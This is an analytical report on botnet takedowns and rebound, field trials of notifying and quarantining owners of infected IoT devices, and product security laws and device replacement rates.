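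### Emotet: a mass removal and a return

Emotet spread through email attachments and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in several countries took control of its servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021.

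Police then replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded at their next scheduled update. The file cut contact with the operators but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the file was set to delete Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's clock. Emotet was due to be deleted from about one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. The 1.6 million figure is a total over nine and a half months, so the lower number is not evidence that computers were cleaned up in the meantime.

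The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that Emotet was active again almost ten months after the January seizure. Emotet had always spread to new victims by email, so lineage persistence is enough to explain its return, even if the removal worked on the computers it reached. The operation did not end the malware family, but it gave defenders most of a year without Emotet, a substantial gain for victims.

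### Mozi: a shutdown by an unknown sender

Mozi infected routers and other household devices, which then passed instructions to one another. OODA Loop reports that Chinese authorities arrested Mozi's developers in 2021, by which time the security company Qihoo 360 had counted over 1.5 million infected devices. Because Mozi spread automatically, it went on infecting thousands of new devices a day for two more years despite the arrests.

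The botnet's activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. According to ESET's research site, WeLiveSecurity, its researchers found an update on 27 September that stopped the original malware, replaced its file, disabled some remote-login services and blocked several network ports. The update also set itself to run whenever the device restarted. Restarting a device would therefore not simply have made it vulnerable again, as it could have if the shutdown had only cleared the malware from memory.

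The update carried a valid signature made with Mozi's private keys. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) suggests that the sender was either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. OODA Loop presents the police as ESET's likely conclusion, but ESET's article leaves both possibilities open. The server hosting the update was first seen on 20 September, over a month after the collapse. ESET found two versions of the instructions, so an earlier one may have caused the August drops, but this is an inference.

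ESET had tracked over 200,000 Mozi devices in 2023, but Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reports that only a small fraction remained active. No other case here combines such a sudden fall with so little sign of revival. The shutdown depended on a secret key that defenders rarely have.

### KV and Raptor Train: router botnets of Chinese state hackers

The hacking group Volt Typhoon used a botnet called KV to hide the Chinese origin of its attacks on US infrastructure. Most of the infected devices were Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received security updates. In December 2023 the FBI obtained a court order, deleted the malware from hundreds of US routers and blocked their contact with the botnet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, restarting a router undid the protection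 and left the device open to reinfection.

The operators tried to rebuild at once. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that they contacted 3,045 devices between 8 and 11 December, whereas before they had infected just over 100 a month. The targets included about a third of all Netgear ProSAFE firewalls online. About 630 devices had contact with the attackers' server on more than one day that month. Lumen treats this as a reinfection rate of 21 per cent, but repeated contact does not prove that the malware was running again. Lumen blocked traffic to the old servers and then to their replacements, and found no new ones in January. A restart could remove the FBI's protection, so this blocking probably did much to stop KV from recovering.

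A related group of infected routers called JDY, which searched the internet for targets, shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024. Lumen suspected that the FBI had concentrated on KV and that JDY shrank because its operators were busy trying to save KV. By 2026 JDY had more than 1,500 devices again, according to Lumen's *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. Lumen describes this as more than doubling since the takedown, which is correct when measured from the low of 650, but JDY had only recovered to roughly its size before the takedown. It had also expanded from two Cisco router models to equipment from at least seven manufacturers, which made it less dependent on particular products.

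Reports of KV's own return are less convincing. SecurityWeek reported that SecurityScorecard had announced the botnet's re-emergence in November 2024. SC Media's *Dismantled Volt Typhoon botnet’s restoration underway* adds that the hackers had broken into nearly 30 per cent of the visible Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers in little over a month. JDY used the same two models, and SC Media gives "JDYFJ" as another name for the botnet, so SecurityScorecard may have been observing JDY's recovery. In 2026, Lumen still described the main KV group as largely defunct.

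Raptor Train was a much bigger botnet. In September 2024 the FBI took over its servers and sent commands that disabled the malware on infected devices. The operators tried to stop the FBI by flooding its equipment with traffic, but failed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, which appears to be a cumulative total. Lumen counted a peak of just over 60,000 active devices in June 2023 and about 30,000 in August 2024.

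A device stayed in the Raptor Train botnet for 17 days on average, so the operators had to infect about 1,800 devices a day to keep 30,000 in the botnet. If they had lost every device but kept their servers, software and attack programs, they could have replaced the devices in about two and a half weeks at that rate. For a botnet with such high turnover, taking the servers matters more than cleaning the devices.

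No comparable count of Raptor Train exists for the period after the operation. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports a warning from several governments that Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon (the group behind Raptor Train) use hijacked home and office devices. The warning suggests that the groups rebuilt their capacity, though not necessarily with the same botnets. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes a cycle of disruption and rebuilding. The cycle continued in August 2026, when US authorities seized domains used by two more Chinese systems, QScan and QTRouter.

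Russian military intelligence also returned after a takedown, using different routers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* describes a January 2024 operation against a network of hundreds of routers that the service was using. By April 2026, the FBI was acting against the same service again over hijacked TP-Link routers.

### Rebound after seizures of attack-for-hire sites

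The best measurements of rebound after a takedown concern "booters", websites that carry out DDoS attacks for paying customers. Many booters do not need infected machines. They send requests with a forged return address to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. Studies of booters therefore measure how operators and customers react to a seizure, but provide little evidence about how long machines stay infected.

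Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of booter seizures. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five returned, half of them within 19 hours, but visits to the revived sites were 80 to 90 per cent below the earlier level. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours.

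To estimate the effect on attacks, Vu and colleagues fitted a regression to two years of weekly counts from four sources. The model predicts the logarithm of the expected count from a time trend, the month and the interventions. A coefficient *b* for an intervention means that it multiplied the expected count by e^*b*. For the first honeypot network, *b* was −0.499, or a drop of 39 per cent. Converting the other coefficients in the same way gives:

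| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Estimated change (95% interval) | Estimated change at Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% (−62% to −3%) | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% (−63% to −13%) | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout alerts for the traffic type booters commonly use | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% (−26% to −4%) | −18% |
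| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | −13% (−20% to −5%) | −9%, not significant |

The drop in attacks after the first wave of seizures lasted at most about six weeks, and the second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the sources. The estimate for the first wave may be too high, because in two sources attacks fell about as much the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound.

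The two biggest booters, which reported over half of all attacks, survived both waves. The later recovery came from small new sites, though customers could also have switched to other kinds of attack. An earlier operation in December 2018 had a similarly short effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found one of the 15 seized sites among the million most popular websites three days after the seizure, under a domain registered six months before it.

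The seizures did drive some operators out of the business. Twenty-three of the 48 booters never returned, and one operator offered his source code for sale. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that, among programs that steal passwords, Vidar filled gaps left by action against its competitor Lumma.

### No untreated comparison group

Nobody knows how these botnets would have developed without the operations. Police do not choose botnets at random and leave similar ones alone for comparison, so a fall after a takedown may include a decline that was already under way. Sality, for example, infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime, according to CyberScoop, but only about 15,000 infected machines remained when defenders acted in 2026. Although the larger figure is a cumulative total, Sality must have lost most of its machines before this operation. A takedown during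 that decline could have looked far more effective than it was.

A British advertising campaign allows a better comparison. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in Britain that booters were illegal. Vu and colleagues describe earlier research that found attacks on British targets stayed level while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended. Other countries are an imperfect control group, but they show how attacks changed where the advertisements didn't run.

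The published cases also overstate the short-term success of takedowns, because police choose botnets they think they can disrupt and announce the operations that go well, often within days. The bias over longer periods is harder to judge, because botnets that return are more likely to be reported than those that stay inactive.

Even simple counts of botnet size before and after a takedown are scarce. One company's figures cover JDY before and after the disruption, but the FBI's main target was KV. For Emotet, the available figures cover how many computers were to be cleaned, but not the size of the botnet that returned. These cases show that operators often rebuild, but they aren't enough to calculate an average rebound rate.

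### PlugX and the case for remote disinfection

PlugX is spying malware that Chinese hackers have used since 2008. In 2020 the group Mustang Panda added a component that spread it on USB sticks. Infected computers kept contacting a command address that the group had abandoned, and the French security company Sekoia took over that address in 2023. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, reported that about 2.5 million IP addresses contacted it over six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on a given day.

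Sekoia found two ways to disinfect the machines. It could send PlugX's built-in self-delete command, or send a program that would also clean any USB stick plugged in at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign mainly used the first method because it was less intrusive. Neither method could reach unplugged sticks or offline computers, so PlugX could spread again from those that were still infected.

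Sekoia did not want to decide alone whether to alter other people's computers, so it offered each country's authorities data on infections in their territory and let them choose. It called this sovereign disinfection. Thirty-four countries asked for data and 22 expressed interest in removing the malware. French authorities launched an operation to remove PlugX from infected computers, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. In January 2025 US authorities announced their own court-approved removal, which covered more than 4,000 computers according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network*.

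The basic objection to remote disinfection is that the computer's owner has not agreed to let the state change it. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) would allow it only in an emergency with no other reasonable solution, and argued that malware active for years was no emergency. But waiting for owners to remove the malware had not worked in those years. Candid.Technology points out that anyone able to intercept PlugX's traffic could take control of infected machines, a risk that Conficker's signature check greatly reduces.

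A second objection is that a removal command could break a computer or router that somebody depends on. US authorities say they test their commands on the affected equipment first, and they reported no effect on the normal functions of devices in the KV and Raptor Train operations, but these are the agencies' assessments of their own work. Complaints are a poor measure of damage because an owner whose router failed might never connect the failure with the FBI, particularly if the notice arrived later through an internet provider.

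Making changes reversible reduces the intrusion but can weaken the protection. Restarting a router from the KV botnet removed the FBI's safeguards. In the April 2026 operation against Russian military intelligence, owners could undo the changes with a factory reset or through the router's settings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. The FBI's commands in that operation also collected evidence about the hackers. The department said the commands did not collect the content of users' communications, but critics can reasonably worry that access granted for repairs will also be used for investigations. A court can limit this by specifying which commands the police may send and what data they may keep.

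Jurisdiction is harder to settle because one command can reach computers in many countries. Police removed Emotet with a file that ran on machines around the world, while Sekoia let each country decide whether to remove PlugX. Sekoia's approach respects national law, but machines stay infected wherever the authorities decline or do not respond.

Internet providers could instead disconnect infected customers until they clean their machines. Another reader of Schneier on Security objected that this would cut off every device in the household and leave the infected computer able to reconnect through another provider or a public hotspot.

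## Field trials of notifying and disconnecting owners of infected devices

At least one Dutch internet provider disconnects customers with infected devices, and in 2017 it let researchers from Delft University of Technology test how well this works. Customers were randomly assigned to be disconnected, emailed or left alone for two weeks. The trial is therefore the closest thing to an experiment on the removal rate.

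### The quarantine trial

The Shadowserver Foundation sent the provider, which had several million customers, a daily list of addresses of devices infected with Mirai. The provider moved the affected customers into a quarantine, or "walled garden", where they could reach only 41 websites, including those for security software, webmail and online banking. Any other page led to a notice about the infection. Customers could leave by filling in a form about what they had done about the infection, by asking the provider's staff, or by waiting 30 days. Nobody checked that the device was clean, but customers who were quarantined repeatedly within a month could no longer use the form to leave.

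In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 123 infected customers of an internet provider to three groups between November 2017 and April 2018. The provider quarantined 40 customers and gave them cleanup advice, emailed the same advice to another 40, and told the other 43 nothing for 14 days. The researchers looked for each customer in Shadowserver's list, honeypot logs and network telescope data, and used the provider's records to follow customers whose addresses changed. Because an infected device can go undetected for days, they kept looking for another 21 days and counted anyone who reappeared as never having been clean.

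They also measured three groups that they had not assigned at random:

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| *Not randomised:* quarantine with an older message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| *Not randomised:* budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
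| *Not randomised:* business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked better than no notice, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.036). The size of the benefit is much less certain because the groups were so small. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in cleanup runs from about 3 to 33 percentage points. For email, it runs from 15 points worse than no notice to 21 points better, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Email does have an obvious weakness, though, since only 8 of the 16 email customers the researchers interviewed remembered getting the message.

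The median times do not show how many devices stayed infected for much longer. If every device in the group without a notice had had the same removal rate, a median of 66 hours would have left about 3 per cent infected after 14 days. In fact, 26 per cent were still infected. Quarantine reduced this share to 8 per cent, which probably matters more than the shorter median, since neglected machines make up most of an old infection.

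The effect of quarantine on the network as a whole is less clear. The number of infected customers fell from about 150 a day to under 80 by the end of the trial, but there was no similar network without the trial to compare it with. The provider could also quarantine only the customers it knew about, and on a typical day Shadowserver's list included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the telescope recorded.

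### Cleanup without a notice

Nearly three-quarters of the customers who were not notified had no infection after two weeks, partly because restarting a device clears Mirai. About 37 per cent of the infections in this group appeared in the telescope data only once or twice and were gone within an hour. Business customers, who are more likely to leave their equipment on, had the slowest cleanup.

But a restart should not keep a device clean for long. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. The restart stopped Mirai on all seven, but six were reinfected, after 2 to 47 minutes on average. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for the 48 hours of the test because it refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password. Yet of the 97 customers quarantined with the older message, only five showed signs of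 infection in the following five months.

Some owners did more than restart a device. About 40 per cent of quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected a device, and others reset their routers, which on some models blocks access from outside. These steps cannot explain why devices also stayed clean in the group that received no notice, and Çetin and colleagues call the low reinfection rate a mystery.

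Another possibility is that rival malware took over some of the devices. The telescope count relied on Mirai's signature, so a device that joined an unrelated botnet could have looked clean. Çetin and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because those customers did not reappear in the other two data sources either. A second trial at the same university gives the idea some support. It counted any sign of scanning as an infection, with or without Mirai's signature, and only 23 of 45 customers without a notice (51 per cent) were clean after two weeks, compared with 74 per cent in the first trial. The mix of devices had changed by then, which could also explain the difference.

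### What owners did after a warning

In this second trial, in May and June 2019, Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues assigned 177 customers of a Dutch provider and its subsidiary to quarantine, email or no notice (*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, 2021). A mail server failed, so 43 customers assigned to email got no notice and were counted in the comparison group. That left 16 in the email group, all from the subsidiary.

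The researchers then telephoned the customers and reached 95. Among those reached, 90 per cent of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 73 per cent of those emailed and 51 per cent of those who received no notice. The email result looks better than in the earlier trial, but it is based on only 11 people.

The notice asked owners to identify the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change its password. Only 24 per cent of the notified customers took all five steps. Ninety-two per cent took at least one, but a fifth of them only identified a device, which does not remove the malware. Some customers took other action, such as unplugging the device or updating its software.

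Following the advice seems to have helped. Customers who did all five steps were an estimated 32 per cent more likely to be rid of the infection than those who did none, but this estimate was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Signs of competing malware on the home network were associated with a 54 per cent lower chance of cleanup. That malware could have been on the same device or on another one that the owner overlooked.

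Owners struggle partly because the provider sees only the household's shared address and cannot tell them which device to fix. In the first trial, about a third of the quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their PC, which cannot clean an infected camera, though many of them also disconnected a device. For *The Thing Doesn’t Have a Name*, Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) listened by telephone as 17 customers with Mirai-infected devices tried to follow the cleanup steps. Only four completed them all. Most thought they had found the right device, but they often did not know how to change its password, and they received no confirmation that they had succeeded.

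### QSnatch and infections that survive a restart

QSnatch, which infects network storage devices made by QNAP, survives a restart because it writes itself into the device's system files and scheduled tasks. It also changes the address from which the device downloads updates, and it can block QNAP's removal tool. CISA and NCSC warn in *Potential Legacy Risk from Malware Targeting QNAP NAS Devices* that attackers can prevent administrators from updating an infected device. Reported infections rose from 7,000 in October 2019 to 62,000 in June 2020.

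Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, compared how long infections lasted among 760 notified customers of a Dutch provider, most of whom had received only emails:

| Malware | Customers | Mean duration | Median duration | Still infected after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSnatch | 228 | 108 days | 76 days | about 30% |
| Windows malware | 425 | 36 days | under a day | about 10% |
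| Mirai | 107 | 19 days | 1 day | none |

In the inflow model, if QSnatch and Mirai infected the same number of devices each day, QSnatch would end up with nearly six times as many infected devices because its infections last that much longer.

QNAP's instructions for removing QSnatch involved 84 actions, which the provider condensed to nine steps. The 57 owners the researchers interviewed rarely found these steps difficult, but 32 of them worked in IT. Getting them to start took time. Of 51 owners with complete records, 24 cleaned the device within two days of the first notice, while six needed 11 to 18 notices. One notice had gone to a mailbox that the owner rarely opened, and another owner at first suspected that the messages were fake.

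The provider was changing computer systems that year, which delayed some notices at random, in a few cases by months. No interviewed owner removed QSnatch before hearing from the provider. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that owners would not have acted without a notice, which is plausible because a restart does not remove QSnatch and the device gives no sign of infection. But the study included only customers who had received a notice. Anyone who happened to clean a device while the notice was delayed would probably never have received one and would be missing from the data.

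### Notices to people who run servers

Much larger trials exist for servers, though most measure patching rather than the removal of infections. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let anyone read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks later, researchers scanned the internet for servers that still had the flaw and looked up the operators' published addresses for abuse complaints. They emailed a random half of about 4,600 contacts on 28 April and the rest on 7 May.

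After eight days, 39.5 per cent of operators in the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8 per cent in the second group, which had not yet been emailed. The second group caught up after receiving its email, and both levelled off at around 57 per cent. An operator counted as having begun once it had patched one server on its list, so the share of servers patched may have been lower.

A 13-point gain from an email is well within the range of effects that the Dutch quarantine trial could not rule out. Server operators are also easier to help than camera owners. All 17 who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done some patching. Their most common reasons for leaving a server vulnerable were that their own scans had missed it or that a customer controlled it. The email told them which machines to check. The researchers left out embedded devices, which made up 56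 per cent of the vulnerable machines they had found, because the owners of many had no way to patch them.

Later campaigns had mixed results. In their review, Çetin and colleagues describe one in which even detailed messages led to only marginal patching overall. In another, letters, phone calls and social media did slightly better than email, but not by enough to justify the cost. Many emails never arrived. Notices worked better for websites that attackers had already infected. In a study of 761,935 such sites, contacting the webmaster directly raised the likelihood of cleanup by over 50 per cent.

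### Japan's NOTICE programme

Japan warns owners of vulnerable devices before the devices are infected. Since February 2019, NICT, a government research institute, has tried to log in to devices across the country with common passwords such as "admin1234". Technology Decisions' *Japan to test for vulnerable IoT devices* explains that when a login succeeds, NICT reports the device to the internet provider, which alerts the customer, and that a support centre answers questions.

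By June 2020 the programme, called NOTICE, had surveyed about 110 million addresses. According to Infosec Institute's *Japan’s IoT scanning project looks for vulnerable IoT devices*, about 100,000 devices offered a login and 2,259 of them had weak passwords. Mirai closes the login service on a device it infects, so a password survey mostly finds uninfected devices. NICT looks for infected devices separately, through the traffic they send, and in 2020 was finding an average of 162 a day.

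NOTICE entered a second phase in April 2024 and now also looks for outdated firmware and for devices that attackers could use to amplify their traffic. *Why Is Security Not Keeping Up as IoT Keeps Growing?* (Takashima, 2026) lists 96 internet providers and 10 device makers as participants. *The Security of Standards-Compliant Devices as Seen in IoT Surveys* (Eto, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the programme detected up to 1,011 devices a day that were probably infected with Mirai.

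None of these figures measures how many owners acted on a warning, and the programme has no comparison group. Infections in Japan have not obviously fallen. In its report on 2024, NICT counted between 730 and 11,500 infected devices a day, with an average of about 2,600. That is far above the 2020 figure, though the two counts may not cover the same malware. The lower number for April 2025 is not clear evidence of progress, because it includes only Mirai, and NICT found that device malware without Mirai's characteristics overtook Mirai worldwide in 2025.

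Owners in Japan can also check for infections themselves. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a website that tests a visitor's home connection without involving the provider or installing anything. The site can reach customers whose providers do nothing, but only if they think to visit it.

### Why few providers do this

Most of the evidence on household devices comes from Dutch providers that already had staff to deal with infections and were willing to work with researchers. A typical provider has little reason to do the same. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) points out that an infected machine mostly harms other people, while the provider pays for the notices and the support calls that follow. It cites a survey in which Dutch providers notified or quarantined only about 10 per cent of their infected customers, although they claimed to notify every customer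 they knew was infected.

About half the customers quarantined in the trial telephoned the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got an email. Of the 76 customers interviewed, 17 said they were satisfied with how the provider had handled things and 9 were unhappy or angry, some because they ran a small business from home and had lost income. A few customers threatened to leave the provider. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

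Providers have one reason of their own to act. Noroozian notes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that many of the infected devices are routers the providers supplied. A provider can sometimes repair these remotely, as Deutsche Telekom did in 2016.

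## Product security laws and the stock of unpatchable devices

A notice or a quarantine does little good if the owner has no way to fix the device. An unpatchable device is a connected device that nobody will fix, because no update exists, the owner cannot install one, or the maker has ended support. Such devices can stay in a worm's reservoir until somebody unplugs them. Since 2020 several governments have introduced security laws for household devices, but most of their requirements apply only to new products. The laws' effect on botnets therefore depends on how quickly people replace the devices they already own.

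### Who gains from fixing a device

A camera maker earns nothing from writing an update three years after a sale. Buyers can't judge a camera's security in a shop, so a maker that spends more on security can't easily charge more.

Owners lose little when a device joins a botnet, because it usually keeps working. A study at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that Mirai's 2016 attack on the website Krebs on Security cost the owners of the infected devices about $13.50 per device in electricity and bandwidth (Krebs on Security, 2018). By comparison, 56 per cent of organisations in a Netscout Arbor survey had lost between $10,000 and $100,000 to DDoS attacks in a year.

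Owners also seem more willing to remove malware than to fix a vulnerability it could use. Among users of the Japanese checking website described in *Am I Infected?* who returned for a second test, 59 of the 67 with an infection had removed it, but only 75 of the 151 with a vulnerability had fixed it. People who return are probably more careful than most, so both rates are likely to be lower among owners in general. Internet providers could press owners who don't act, but most providers have little financial reason to.

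Makers often stop supporting a device long before people stop using it. A router can work for ten years or more, and each extra year of updates takes engineering time on a model the maker no longer sells. The maker may also depend on a chip supplier that has stopped maintaining its own software.

Some makers disappear altogether. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) track makers of popular connected devices. In 2025 they removed 35 of the previous year's 458 makers from their list because the companies had left the market or their product websites no longer worked. Qardio, which made blood pressure monitors, stopped shipping products in late 2024 but, according to customers, took orders until August 2025. Researchers had found vulnerabilities in its monitor and its apps.

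Attackers exploit routers that manufacturers no longer support. Such routers made up most of the KV botnet, and in May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were infecting old routers, many of them Linksys models, and renting them out as proxies. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many unsupported routers are still in use.

### Whose devices get infected

A few makers account for a large share of infections. From July to September 2020, Rodríguez, Noroozian and colleagues contacted addresses that were scanning a network telescope with Mirai's signature (*Superspreaders*, 2021). They identified 31,950 infected devices from 70 makers in 68 countries. Nine makers accounted for about 42 per cent of all infections and the other 61 for about 9 per cent. The researchers could not identify who made the rest.

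| Maker | Headquarters | Share of infections with a known maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | China | 28% |
| Avtech | Taiwan | 25% |
| MikroTik | Latvia | 7% |
| Xiongmai | China | 7% |
| Synology, Merit Lilin, TP-Link, QNAP and Huawei | China and Taiwan | 3% each |

These shares do not show whose products are least secure, because the study did not adjust for the number of devices each company sold. The researchers also identified companies by the brand on the login page, and the actual manufacturer may be different. Still, the concentration suggests that governments could achieve a lot by dealing with a handful of companies, and the same brands appeared in most countries.

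Updates alone would not have been enough. Of the 70 makers, 37 offered software for download, including Hikvision and Avtech, but only 18 gave any advice on protecting the device. About a third offered no software, no instructions for changing the password and no security advice. Of the devices whose type the researchers could identify, almost 80 per cent were cameras or video recorders. According to their manuals, most of these had weak built-in passwords.

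### What the laws require

The main measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Start | Main requirement | Effect on devices already in homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's connected device law | January 2020 | "Reasonable" security features | None |
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, a stated support period | None |
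| EU radio equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks, personal data and payments | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting | Covers them |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure design, and updates for a support period | None, unless someone substantially modifies the product |
| US limits on foreign-made routers | In force | Approval for new models | None |

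California's law applies to makers of connected devices sold in the state. If owners can log in to a device from outside their local network, the maker can comply by giving each unit its own password or by making the owner choose one before first use. The law does not set a minimum period for which makers must provide updates. Only the state attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce it.

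Britain's rules also ban the shared factory passwords that Mirai relied on, and they cover importers and shops as well as manufacturers. Manufacturers must state how long they will supply security updates, but they can choose any length. They declare their own compliance, and InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* notes that no outside body has to test the product. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Australia has enforced similar rules since March 2026, according to Compliance & Risks' *Product Cybersecurity Regulations in 2026*.

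The EU's radio equipment rules come closer to addressing botnets, because they require that an internet-connected device not harm the network or misuse its resources. They cover only equipment that uses radio, so they do not apply to a camera that connects only by cable.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Makers must normally support a product for at least five years, and longer if people can be expected to use it for longer. They can offer less only if the product's expected life is less than five years.

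For now, only the Act's reporting duties apply. A maker that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (ENISA, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The reports go to national response teams and ENISA through a platform that Markovic described as live in mid-September (*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

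These reporting duties also apply to products already on the market (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*), but the duty to supply updates does not. So a maker may have to report that attackers are exploiting a camera it sold in 2019, but not have to fix it.

### Labels and limits on foreign routers

Security labels are meant to change makers' incentives by letting buyers compare the security of products. Singapore introduced a four-level labelling scheme in 2020. The lowest level requires unique default passwords and software updates. For the highest, a laboratory also tries to break into the product. The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but Wi-Fi routers must have at least the lowest level to go on sale. Japan opened a voluntary four-level scheme in March 2025. It rates new products, while the country's NOTICE programme looks for weak devices already in use.

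The US label, the Cyber Trust Mark, is voluntary and has not yet reached shops (DiMolfetta, October 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the scheme, has proposed that makers renew their certification every three years and is taking comments until 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). A code on the label would link to information on how long the maker promises to support the product. This would help careful buyers, but a voluntary label does little about the cheapest products, because their makers can leave it off.

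The FCC has also put foreign-made consumer routers on its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk. New models on the list cannot get the authorisation they need for sale. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models authorised earlier can stay on sale, but that any new variant needs fresh authorisation.

Companies can apply for conditional approval. Asus has approval until 6 March 2028, while TP-Link still had none in September (Oberoi, 2026, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*). Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* reports two further approvals.

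### How fast the old stock disappears

Suppose a country has a constant number of devices, all insecure, and owners replace a randomly chosen share *r* of them each year. If every new device is secure, the share of insecure devices after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. With *r* = 10 per cent, about 35 per cent of devices are still insecure after ten years. The share falls to half in about six and a half years, but takes about 28 years to reach 5 per cent.

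Now suppose that only a share *c* of new devices is secure. The insecure share becomes

(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *r*)^*t*,

which can never fall below 1 − *c*. After ten years it is:

| Devices replaced each year | All new devices secure | 80% secure | 50% secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 68% | 80% |
| 10% | 35% | 48% | 67% |
| 20% | 11% | 29% | 55% |

Replacing devices faster helps much less when many new ones are insecure. Raising the replacement rate from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the insecure share by 24 percentage points if every new device is secure, but by only 12 points if half are.

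Random replacement is a simplification. If every device lasted exactly ten years, none of the old stock would remain after ten. Real devices probably fall between these two cases, with some forgotten cameras lasting much longer than average. The total number of devices is also growing. If it doubled from 100 to 200 over the ten years, 35 old devices would remain, and at 80 per cent compliance 33 of the 165 newer ones would be insecure, for a total of 68 insecure devices instead of 48.

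Infections can fall faster than the number of insecure devices, because a smaller pool also slows the spread. In the earlier model with reinfection, a worm with a reproduction number of 5 infects 80 of every 100 vulnerable devices. If only 35 of those 100 devices remain vulnerable, the reproduction number falls to 1.75 and infections fall to about 15. The same reduction would make a worm that started at 2 die out. Both results assume that attackers find no new way in, but operators have often added new exploits.

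### Compliance so far

Many device makers were not ready shortly before the UK rules took effect. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for the UK's technology department (DSIT), found that 17 of 33 makers met the password requirement for all their products and 19 had a contact for reporting flaws. Only nine stated a support period for everything they sold. The researchers approached many more companies, but some refused to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply, so the true rates may have been lower.

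Panesar and colleagues looked at public websites instead, which avoids that problem. In 2025, 199 of 491 makers worldwide (41 per cent) had a policy for receiving reports of flaws, up from 10 per cent in 2018. Of the 491, 136 (28 per cent) also gave the timelines that the UK rules require. Of 68 makers new to the survey, 16 had a policy, so newcomers partly offset the progress of established brands.

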